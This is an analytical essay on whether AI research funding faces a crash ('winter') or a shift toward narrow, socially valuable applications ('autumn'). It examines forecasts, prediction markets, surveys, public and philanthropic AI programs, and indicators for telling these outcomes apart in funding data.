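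Forecasts of AI investment have been more accurate about its direction than its size. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, 74 people predicted annual investment in AI companies. Their combined forecast, in 2021 dollars, was $634 billion for 2025 and $1.89 trillion for 2032. The closest match in Stanford's data is corporate investment, which reached a record $581.7 billion in 2025, or about $490 billion in 2021 dollars. If that is the right comparison, the forecasters correctly expected a boom but overestimated 2025 investment by about 30 percent.

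The 2023 essay also contains a growth forecast, that ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable within one to two years. OpenAI was still making large losses in 2026. ChatGPT itself might be profitable excluding research and training costs, but the forecast should have included that qualification.

Predicting the peak has been just as hard. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that hype for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) had just passed its peak, according to AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025). Private AI investment more than doubled the next year. Hype can fall while investment rises, so Gartner's estimate may still have been right, but an investor who sold because of it would have missed a record year for investment.

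### What researchers expect

The survey people cite most often in this debate comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research published that March. Of its 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about 20 percent were students. Fifty-three percent were from North America.

Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Journalists soon narrowed the question to large language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question that way, while The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it only in the headline and kept the original wording in the text. The difference matters for funding because a researcher who doubts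 all current approaches may want money for new ones, while one who doubts only language models may be content with another existing method.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 percent of the respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23 percent chose the direct pursuit. The larger group could easily include people who want AGI built carefully, so the result does not show a preference for narrow applications. It does not show support for stopping either, since 70 percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI and that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it.

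The questions on hype have bigger flaws. Only 36 percent of respondents, about 170 people, answered them, and AAAI warns that this group selected itself. Of these, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The panel took this to mean that people overrate AI, which is probably what most respondents meant, but someone who thought the public underrated it would have given the same answer. The next question was how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. The most common answer, from 74 percent, was that hype drives research directions.

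These questions were not about whether research budgets would fall. Respondents might believe that scaling won't produce AGI and still expect their funders to fund scaling for another decade. The sample is also mostly academics, while executives and investors decide how much the frontier labs can spend. Everyone answered before the mathematical results of 2026, so the 76 percent may no longer reflect current opinion.

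A majority supported a public repository of AI predictions, with regular checks on their accuracy. The report gives the total as 59 percent, but the two groups it adds together, 40 and 29 percent, make 69.

### What forecasting platforms measure

People bet on questions about an AI crash with play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket. The probabilities below are from before the market fell in autumn 2026.

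- Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* stood at 36 percent in December 2025, with 20 traders. A sustained 20 percent fall in seven large technology companies over three months would be enough. So would a 15 percent fall in the Nasdaq-100 index, if major media blamed an AI bubble.
- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* stood at 39 percent in April 2026, with 33 traders. At least three major news outlets have to call a sustained downturn a burst or a crash. A 30 percent fall lasting three months in three leading companies would qualify, and so could a documented reduction in AI venture funding.
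- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* had 71 traders in May 2026. They gave a 20 percent chance by the end of 2026 and 41 percent by the end of 2027. A fund that holds the seven companies has to lose 35 percent within ten trading days.
- Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by* (2025) stood at 24 percent for the end of 2026, also in May. At least three events from a list have to happen within 90 days, such as Nvidia's shares closing 50 percent below their record or a chip fund falling 40 percent below its own. Traders had bet about $2.9 million, according to Polymarket.
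- Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* stood at 65 percent in April 2026, with 91 traders. It requires only a consensus among economists that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point in the decade.
- Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* stood at 24 percent in 2025, with 54 traders and a deadline of 2031. People have to act with the aim of stopping AI development, and capabilities have to stall for at least 12 months.

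The question with the highest probability does not require a crash. The thresholds also matter a great deal, because the same market fall could nearly count as a burst on one site and fall far short on another. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq-100, was about 12 percent below its record, not far from one site's 15 percent trigger. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in two months that autumn, well short of Polymarket's 40 percent threshold.

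Prices on the small Manifold markets may not closely reflect the markets' criteria. A 36 percent chance over about a year is roughly 3.5 percent a month, and a 20 percent chance over the seven and a half months from mid-May is roughly 3 percent a month. But a 35 percent fall in ten trading days is far more extreme than a 20 percent fall over three months, so its monthly chance should be much lower. Traders' mood may have changed between December and May, or at least one of the two prices was poor.

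In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of a crash in the same seven companies before 2027. Questions on other measures have other problems. Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) tracks sales that reached $41.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. Most of these sales are other companies' capital spending, and a small dip caused by late deliveries would resolve the question.

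In an older attempt to measure a winter directly, Anthony (2018), a Metaculus user, asked forecasters to predict an "AI winter index" for the end of 2021, and 79 did. Their combined forecast was −0.632 and the result was −0.5. The forecast was reasonably close, but a single index number can't show whether research funding or something else changed.

None of these questions would show an AI autumn, in which funding shifts to narrow applications. If funders moved half their research money from general-purpose AI to medicine and kept the total steady, the change would not necessarily resolve any market on the list.

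### How much the record can prove

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of a winter by 2030, another gives 25 percent, and an observer trusts them equally. If no winter comes, the observer should favor the first by a factor of only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which moves the odds from 50–50 to about 56–44. That outcome would hardly help the observer tell which forecaster is better, and there have been very few winters to learn from.

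The warnings are also not independent, so ten of them may be only as informative as two or three independent ones. Floridi cited three articles from 2019 that discussed a coming winter, along with the BBC article that popularized "AI autumn". Marcus and Chawla's group both worried about the same application.

Many forecasters also have something to gain or lose. Marcus had argued for years for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach that might attract more money if funders tired of deep learning. Venture investors such as Okike gain if others come to share their view of which companies are overpriced. The 2023 essay's author worked on AI governance and admitted that a winter would probably end that job, but said it would also be a relief because humanity was unprepared for more powerful systems. At the end of the AIhub discussion, in which most of the experts were hopeful,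 Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol said, "I guess we are a biased crowd". These interests don't make anyone wrong, and they favor different forecasts, so an observer can't correct for them by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

Forecasts of AI progress are a poor guide to future funding. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* predicted "no 'wall'" and gave an 85 percent chance that an AI system would score above 90 percent on a test of programming skill by August 2026. Such predictions are specific and easy to check, but funders can lose patience while test scores are still rising. The AI industry had its worst market fall in years in the same autumn that its systems solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

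## The case for a turn to socially valuable narrow applications

People who expect an AI autumn don't need to predict a crash. Their argument starts from what funders want, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Building general-purpose AI is very expensive, and nobody knows whether it will pay off.
2. Narrow systems bring measurable benefits sooner.
3. Funders answer to voters, boards or donors, who want to see results.
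4. Funders will therefore move research money from general-purpose AI to narrow applications.

Nobody disputes the cost in the first premise, since Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion. But an uncertain project can attract money if the possible payoff is large enough. Suppose $100 million invested in a general-purpose lab has a 5 percent chance of returning $5 billion and otherwise returns nothing, while the same sum invested in a medical product has a 60 percent chance of returning $200 million. The expected return is $250 million for the lab and $120 million for the medical product, so an investor who can afford many such bets should prefer the lab. An official who has to show a legislature something useful within two years would prefer the medical product. The investor and the official choose differently even though both answer to somebody, as the third premise requires.

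The second premise was stronger in 2020, when general-purpose systems had few paying customers. These systems now often produce returns in software sooner than narrow systems do in medicine.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the same people fund both kinds of work. If venture investors leave frontier labs and buy government bonds, hospitals gain nothing. A foundation that starts paying for school software moves money out of general-purpose AI only if it was funding that before.

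### Acemoglu's recommendation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues that AI research should change direction. In *Redesigning AI*, a 2021 essay in Boston Review, he argued that companies put too much effort into automating jobs and too little into tools that make workers more productive or give them new things to do. He doesn't expect markets to correct this, partly because a company that automates doesn't bear the full cost to the workers it lays off. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson point to renewable energy as a precedent, where subsidies, regulation and public pressure changed what energy researchers worked on.

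Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work tasks, and that using it would be profitable within the decade in about 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, with average cost savings of 14.4 percent on each. He thought larger gains would require the industry to build models that give workers reliable information, rather than general human-like chatbots. His inputs came from studies of early models, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems could do, but his case for redirecting research doesn't depend on it.

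This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the prediction of an AI autumn. Acemoglu calls for government action because he thinks companies will otherwise carry on as they are, but if funding were about to shift anyway, the government would not need to redirect it.

Acemoglu also uses a different criterion from Lighthill. He would approve of a general-purpose model that helps an electrician find a fault, but not of a narrow system that only replaces cashiers. Lighthill, who praised industrial automation and rejected general machine intelligence, would probably have made the opposite choice.

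### Four programs and what they pay for

The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, looks most like the predicted shift. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports the first awards, worth more than $320 million. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited further applications in March, and the department had selected 278 projects by July. By then, more than 15 agencies were taking part and federal commitments had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of the goals are specific, such as finding the causes of rare childhood cancers, predicting when infrastructure needs repair and planning the power grid.

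It is hard to tell how much of the $5 billion is new money for research. The agencies are also contributing datasets and the use of their facilities, and the White House doesn't break down the total or say what period it covers. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counts another $800 million from partners, but this includes computing credits and access to companies' models as well as cash.

*Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agencies behind the mission face significant budget cuts. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on a congressional energy subcommittee, objected that the administration had proposed a 7 percent cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science for 2026 and had ended billions of dollars in grants, according to AIP, a physics organization that reports on science policy. The White House has also asked Congress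 to protect AI funding at the National Science Foundation while shrinking the rest of the agency. So the administration seems to be favoring AI over other science, which is different from favoring narrow AI over general-purpose AI.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) aims to get more companies and public bodies to use AI, which only 13.5 percent of EU businesses did at the time. It assigns around €1 billion (about $1.2 billion) to healthcare, manufacturing, defense, public services and other sectors. The money comes from existing EU programs such as Horizon Europe, so much of it would probably have paid for research or technology anyway. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* describes the €1 billion in funding calls as already earmarked in 2026. But it is not clear exactly what that sum covers. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307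 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) describes a €221.8 million call in January that supports the strategy but also funds quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds.

The same strategy also supports general-purpose AI. In February, the European Commission opened a competition to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. In June, the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

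Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, has committed $500 million to making AI serve the public. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first $8 million of grants, from May, and another $10 million to be awarded through an open call. Nine organizations received $500,000 each, mostly for policy research, advocacy, journalism or education. Another $3 million went to a program that will hold community discussions about AI in libraries. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a smaller fund with similar aims, which pays civil society groups to campaign for legal protections. These funders are trying to redirect AI through laws and public opinion, as Acemoglu recommends, and they pay for little technical research.

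The nonprofit Current AI began at a Paris summit in early 2025 with money from the French government, foundations and companies. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* reports initial funding of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. By July 2026, Current AI had made its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. One project is building datasets for more than 50 African languages. Current AI has also launched a general chatbot, which it hopes will lead to a free public alternative to commercial products.

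The table compares the four programs with the $294.2 billion that, by Beating's count, frontier labs raised in the first 11 months of 2026.

| Program | Announced size | Share of frontier labs' 2026 fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5.8 billion, including partners | 2.0% |
| Apply AI | About $1.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | 0.2% |
| Current AI | More than $400 million | 0.1% |

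The programs total roughly $7.9 billion, an amount the labs raised about every nine days. Both the labs and the programs spend much of their money on things other than research, and some of the programs' sums cover several years.

There is no sign that any of these funders cut spending on general-purpose AI to pay for more applications, and two of the four programs have started general-purpose projects of their own. A small program could still be the start of a larger shift.

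Smaller grants better fit the idea of a socially valuable narrow application. The Gates Foundation's *Fab AI Foundation* (2026) records a July 2026 commitment of $4 million over 29 months to adapt small open models for classrooms in sub-Saharan Africa. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports grants of up to $250,000 each for work on African languages. More than 800 teams applied for the 26 grants, so many people wanted to do the work.

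Some of this philanthropy depends on the success of general-purpose AI. Microsoft and Google's charitable arm help fund the African language grants, and DeepMind backs Current AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits to explore uses of AI, and most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A collapse in the labs' value could therefore reduce funding for applications when, according to the autumn argument, it should grow.

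### How funders describe the problem

A funder's call for proposals shapes a project before anyone has designed it. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) studied 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements that 23 funders published between 2017 and 2025. The programs were worth about $410 million in total, which frontier labs raised about every 11 hours in 2026.

The researchers searched Google for combinations of terms such as "public health", "machine learning" and "grant", which gave 296 links, and then followed references to other programs. They kept documents that funders had published themselves, that addressed a social problem and that included funding details. They left out AI for natural science, so the study would mostly have excluded a program like the Genesis Mission. One researcher then labeled passages in every document, a colleague checked the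 labels, and the team grouped them into themes.

Lin and colleagues placed these themes on a spectrum. At one end, funders start from the technology and assume it will help. At the other, they start from a particular community's problem and treat AI as one possible tool. Microsoft's announcement of a humanitarian program was near the first end, because the company called AI a "game changer" for relief organizations without explaining which of their difficulties it could solve. A call for climate projects in Africa was nearer the second, because its funders described local droughts and wildfires and asked applicants who would benefit and how they had consulted those people.

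The documents mostly addressed very large problems, with six on public health and six on development. Only two defined AI. Many set technical criteria for success. Google's AI Impact Challenge, for instance, suggested measuring speed, accuracy, cost or scalability. Where funders asked applicants to involve local people at all, they usually wanted advice late in the project, when the team was ready to deploy its system.

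Projects lasted between three months and five years, with a median of a year and a half. Lin and colleagues noticed a general lack of money to keep systems running after projects ended. One funding call required applicants to find that money themselves. Many funders offered computing and technical training, but none of the documents mentioned training in how to work with communities.

Some funders did better. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, ran a competition on young people's mental health in Britain and South Africa. It got fewer South African applications than it had hoped for, so for the next round it had a research center in Africa lead the selection of projects. It also allowed more time and added a person with experience of mental illness to the selection panel.

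The study weakens the claim that narrow systems quickly show measurable benefits. A clinic might receive an accurate diagnostic tool but have nobody to maintain it when the grant ends after 18 months. The funder could still report a success if it had only asked about accuracy. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found many AI projects for social good stopped once the team had published a paper.

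However, Lin and colleagues analyzed what funders wrote and did not follow the projects that won funding. Their sample is small, English-only and not statistically representative. They also began from the view that AI developers have more power than the communities they work with, so another team might have read the same documents more generously.

### Whether general models take over narrow tasks

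A funder who pays for a narrow system risks seeing the next general model do the same job. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that these systems then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, including DARPA's speech program of the 1970s.

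But Sutton's essay is about methods, though people often apply it to products. The programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go used general methods, search and learning, but each could play only one game. A funder could therefore accept Sutton's lesson and still pay for narrow applications, as long as they didn't depend on hand-written knowledge.

Better evidence that general products beat specialized ones comes from finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained on text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank JPMorgan compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best general model. On a test of linked questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent and BloombergGPT 43 percent. BloombergGPT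 was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies in financial documents.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) provides a closer comparison. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave one of its general models extra training in code and designed a procedure by hand for choosing which answers to submit. This system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. A newer model, o3, later attempted the same problems without the procedure and scored about 396 points, enough for a gold medal. The procedure had lost most of its value within months, but o3 was better in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that specializing was a mistake.

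In mathematics, too, a general model overtook specialized systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They reached the silver medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some answers took days. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached the gold medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

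Specialized systems have remained more competitive with general ones on tasks that aren't mainly about language. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, which took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. DeepMind then released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A general chatbot can't replace AlphaFold by training on more text, although it can run AlphaFold for a biologist.

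AlphaFold is a strong example of a valuable narrow system, but it only weakly supports moving money away from general-purpose AI. DeepMind's stated aim was general intelligence, and Google paid for the work. AlphaFold also used attention, a technique that lets a network weigh how different parts of its input relate and that is central to language models. Researchers had developed attention largely for machine translation, so work on a narrow application had contributed to the general research that later helped biology.

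Small models can run on local devices, which is an advantage even when a large model gives better answers. The Next Web reports that Current AI worked with the Indian government on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 languages without an internet connection. A village school with no connection can use such a device. Hospitals may also want to run models locally to keep patients' records on their own computers.

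A specialized model may also perform nearly as well as a much larger general one while costing far less to run. Google's MedGemma, a 2025 medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored within three percentage points of the much larger general model DeepSeek R1 on a test of medical exam questions, at about a tenth of the running cost. However, exam scores aren't evidence that a model makes patients healthier.

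Building a specialized model saves money only if people use it enough. Suppose a team can build one for $2 million and run it for $0.001 per question, while a general model costs $0.02 per question. The specialized model pays for itself after about 105 million questions. If the general model's price falls to a third of that, the break-even point rises to about 353 million. A national health service might ask that many questions, but a small charity would probably do better to rent the general model.

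Many narrow models start as general ones, which also makes the choice between the two less stark. MedGemma, for example, is adapted from Google's general Gemma model. The European Commission describes two common ways to make such a model. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on text from a field such as medicine or law. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. Both are much cheaper than training a large model from scratch.

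The low cost of these projects is a problem for the prediction of an autumn, which requires total research funding to hold up. To spend what frontier labs raised in 11 months of 2026, funders would need about 74,000 projects the size of the Gates Foundation's classroom grant. Some narrow work is far more expensive, especially drug trials and robots. But if funders stopped supporting general-purpose AI and paid only for adapting existing models, they would probably spend much less in total, which would be a winter even though research had shifted to narrow applications.

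### Narrow and socially valuable are different things

Narrow AI can serve any purpose, including advertising. Programs that predict which advertisement a person will click, such as Meta's, are among its most profitable applications. If investors lost faith in general-purpose AI and moved their money into better advertising, that would be an AI autumn, but few people would call it AI for social good.

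Weapons are another example. Of the 18 Genesis Mission challenges that the White House listed in July 2026, four directly concern health, and three others concern the design of conventional and nuclear weapon parts, materials for the nuclear arsenal, and ways to trace nuclear material to its source. The EU's strategy includes AI for cancer screening as well as for battlefield awareness and drones. Many voters value such military work because they want to deter an attack, while others think it makes war more likely, and counting narrow projects can't settle that disagreement.

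General-purpose systems can also be socially valuable. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a letter about disability benefits may gain as much as the user of a specialized program. So a shift to narrow applications wouldn't necessarily benefit society more, and someone who wants AI to be more beneficial doesn't have to favor cutting general research.

Labels make this harder to judge, since "social good" appeals to donors much as "AI" appeals to investors. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warns that European money for AI adoption could go to "AI-washing", projects that promise innovation and deliver little, as it says happened with earlier EU-backed schemes. An official under pressure to spend €1 billion on applications may accept a weak project because it has the right label. Lin and colleagues' findings suggest that funders could partly remedy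 this by asking applicants who would benefit and how those people would know, and then paying someone to check after the project ends.

### Whether applications would keep general research alive

If most applications run on general models, application makers could keep funding general research even after other funders lost interest. The amount would depend on how much of their revenue they pass on to frontier labs and how much of that the labs spend on research. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If application makers passed on 20 percent of their revenue and the labs spent a quarter of that on research, customers would have to buy $240 billion of applications a year to cover that computing alone.

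Many applications wouldn't contribute even this much. Current AI's chatbot runs on Apertus, a general language model that two Swiss universities and a national computing center developed and released for anyone to use, as EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains. The Gates Foundation's classroom project will also start from open models. These projects benefit from general research that others paid for, and they can keep using the models without funding the next ones.

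Each school or hospital does best by using an open model and letting others pay to improve it, which economists call a free-rider problem. As a result, general research gets less money than its users would collectively want. Governments can fill the gap, as Switzerland has done with Apertus and the EU plans to do with its 24-language model. Companies also release open models for commercial reasons, but they could stop if the releases no longer helped them.

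A funder interested only in applications might accept this for several years, because existing models would keep working. Problems would start when developers wanted a capability that none of the old models had. Those who used open models would then depend on a government or company that had kept funding general research, and those who rented a lab's model could face higher prices if only one or two labs had survived.

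## How to tell a winter from an autumn in the figures

An analyst who knew how much was spent on general-purpose and narrow work in two different years could tell an AI winter from an AI autumn. The analyst could also identify a third outcome, concentration, in which general-purpose work gains funding while narrow work loses it. Concentration here means concentration in one kind of research, not in a small number of companies.

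### A worked example

Suppose funders spend 100 units on AI research in the starting year, 70 on general-purpose work and 30 on narrow applications. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible results three years later, adjusted for inflation.

| | General-purpose | Narrow | Total | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| **Winter** | 25 (−64%) | 15 (−50%) | 40 (−60%) | 38% |
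| **Autumn** | 35 (−50%) | 55 (+83%) | 90 (−10%) | 61% |
| **Concentration** | 80 (+14%) | 10 (−67%) | 90 (−10%) | 11% |

An analyst can identify the winter from the total alone, but can't tell the autumn from the concentration that way, because the total is 90 in both. An analyst who looked only at shares might mistake the winter for a turn to applications, because the narrow share rises from 30 to 38 percent even though narrow work loses half its money. In the autumn, by contrast, narrow work gains 25 of the 35 units that general-purpose work loses.

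Real figures will rarely be this clear, so the test needs thresholds. These are illustrative, and nobody has agreed on them:

- **Winter:** the total is at least 40 percent lower after three years.
- **Autumn:** the total is within 20 percent of its starting level, general-purpose work has lost at least a quarter of its money, and narrow work has gained.
- **Concentration:** the total is within 20 percent of its starting level, narrow work has lost at least a quarter of its money, and general-purpose work has gained.

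Many results would fit none of these, such as a 30 percent fall in the total or a boom in which both kinds of work gain. Inflation can also change the answer. If prices rise 12 percent over the three years, a total of 90 in current dollars is worth about 80 after adjusting for inflation, which is at the edge of the range for an autumn.

### 1986 to 1993

There is a total for US spending on AI research after the bust, but none for before it. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) put it at just above $200 million a year from 1990. The federal government paid about three-quarters of this, most of it through the Defense Department. The total leaves out research that companies did for themselves, which the department guessed was worth $50 million to $100 million.

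Prices rose by about 10 percent between 1990 and 1993, so steady spending meant a small fall in real terms. Any deep fall must have come earlier. For research funding to have fallen 40 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1993, funders would have had to spend about $250 million in 1986. Nobody has shown whether they did, partly because DARPA paid for much of its AI research through larger programs, as *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) points out.

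DARPA's spending on expert systems is better documented. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a secondary account, spending rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, then dropped to $3 million, a cut of 42 percent. Someone who watched only this budget in 1988 would have seen growth, even though the Lisp machine market had collapsed a year earlier.

The evidence on what the money paid for is indirect. The Commerce Department found that basic research made up about half of the total in 1993 and was losing ground to applied work, because defense officials wanted results from a shrinking budget. AAAI made its case to DARPA in 1994 partly by promising help for health care, education and manufacturing. But basic and applied research don't correspond neatly to general-purpose and narrow work. For example, *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) describes DARPA's search for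 a "generic expert system", which would have been a general tool for building narrow products.

Sales give a different impression from research grants. Revenue at companies selling AI software more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, but four of the largest publicly traded ones together lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over six years. Investors therefore had little reason to fund more AI software, even though customers were still buying it. The period still looks most like a winter with narrower aims, but we can't confirm how deep it was from the research totals.

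### 2021 to 2023

The fall after 2021 was deep but short. *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, a report on American venture capital (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), puts investment in US AI companies at $121.2 billion in 2021 and $70.6 billion in 2023. It fell 42 percent, or 48 percent after inflation, compared with 28 percent before inflation in Stanford University's worldwide series. The number of deals fell only 5 percent, so investors kept funding AI companies but put less money into each deal on average.

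By 2024 investment had recovered to $115.8 billion, about 17 percent below its 2021 level in real terms. This three-year decline is within the illustrative range for an autumn or a concentration. Beating's figures suggest concentration, because computer vision, healthcare and office automation lost most of their funding while frontier labs raised far more. But these figures cover only investment in companies, and other research funding may have fallen much less.

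### 2025 and 2026

Private investment in AI was still growing fast through September 2026. US AI companies raised $355.9 billion in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. AI startups worldwide raised $102 billion in the third quarter, compared with $45 billion in the same quarter a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These figures rule out a winter in private investment through September, but not one that began with the market fall that autumn. The first figures for October don't settle whether one did. AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) counted $20.83 billion for US startups of every kind, 25 percent less than in September but 71 percent more than a year before.

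None of these sources separates general-purpose from narrow AI work, but the growth favored frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic received about a third of the $698.3 billion that investors put into startups worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчурный рынок вырос до $698,3 млрд за три квартала 2026 года* (2026) ("The global venture market grew to $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026").

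It is less clear that anyone else lost funding. US venture deals of less than $100 million totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a pace of about $103 billion for the year. Their share of US venture money fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026 because the total invested in larger deals grew. These figures cover all startups, and small AI companies may have done better or worse. On this evidence, 2025 and 2026 were a lopsided boom, which would become a concentration only if funding for narrow work began to fall.

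### Signs to watch, in order

If trouble starts in the financial markets, it should reach lenders and investors first and published research last. The table lists seven signs in that order, with a public source for each. A government cut would affect grant calls first.

| Sign | Public source | Delay | What would suggest an autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan terms** | FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, for interest rates on company bonds | About a day | Little, since lenders rarely choose research projects |
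| **Funding rounds** | Crunchbase's quarterly reports | Days after the quarter ends | Medical and industrial startups gain as frontier labs lose |
| **Research hiring** | Indeed's data on job advertisements | Weeks | Drug companies and hospitals hire researchers whom labs lay off |
| **Computing for experiments** | Quarterly reports of listed labs, and Epoch AI's estimates | Six weeks to a year | More experiments on specialized models |
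| **Grant calls** | Grants.gov, the US government's list | A day for a call, a year or more for spending totals | As much money, but for specific uses |
| **Doctoral places** | The Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments | Half a year or more | Places move to fields such as medical computing |
| **Publications** | OpenAlex, a free index of research papers | Days after a paper appears, but often years after the grant | Papers on applications replace papers on general methods |

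The signs that appear first are the least informative about what the money is for. Higher interest rates on a cloud company's bonds could come before a winter, an autumn or no change in research. Grant calls and doctoral places are much more informative, but they may not change until a year after funders have made their decisions.

Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the *Venture Monitor* that companies often keep a funding round's terms secret when they have accepted a lower valuation or given investors special protection against losses. A rise in the number of rounds with secret terms could therefore be a warning even if the amount raised holds steady.

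First reports are often revised too. In October 2025, Crunchbase put AI's share of that year's third-quarter venture funding at 46 percent. A year later, International Business Times reported that the new share was 64 percent, up 14 points from a year earlier, which implies that the 2025 figure had since risen to 50 percent. A four-point difference is large enough to hide a small downturn or falsely show one.

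Job advertisements are plentiful but a poor measure of research hiring. By the end of April 2026, more than 47 percent of Indeed's advertisements for software developers mentioned AI, up from 29 percent in January 2025. Most of these employers probably want people who can use AI rather than do research on it. An analyst would have to pick out research jobs by title and employer, and would still miss people whom labs recruit privately.

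Grant calls have a similar weakness, because an agency can publish its usual number of calls and then award fewer grants. The American think tank SCSP (2024) found that the US government's figures for AI research lacked "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting", and that temporary budgets made them even harder to follow.

Publication counts are the last figures to reflect a change in funding, and they are becoming harder to interpret. A paper published in 2028 may report work that a funder approved in 2025. AI tools also make papers quicker to write, so the number of papers could keep rising for years after research budgets fall.

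### False signals

Changes in what is labeled AI can distort counts of its funding. In 1994 the Commerce Department described AI as merging with other software into a "Knowledge Automation Industry", and a count of AI funding would have missed work under that name. The opposite now happens when the *Venture Monitor* includes AI among its categories for the payments company Stripe and the betting site Polymarket. An analyst could avoid both errors by choosing a fixed set of research groups and following their budgets, whatever they call their work.

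A lab may spend less because falling chip prices have made its experiments cheaper. Suppose it spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff. If the price of computing halves, the lab can run the same experiments with the same people for $70 million. Its budget has fallen 30 percent with no loss of research. Salaries and the number of researchers would help show whether a smaller budget is harming research. They would also help prevent the opposite error, which is to mistake a larger budget for more research when it has risen only to cover more expensive computing.

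In the first quarter of 2026, American venture investors put $195.6 billion into five companies, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Without more rounds like these, the next quarter's total would fall steeply even if other startups did well. Announced sums also overstate new funding. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter. It is therefore worth calculating the total with and without the five largest deals, and counting money when a company receives it.

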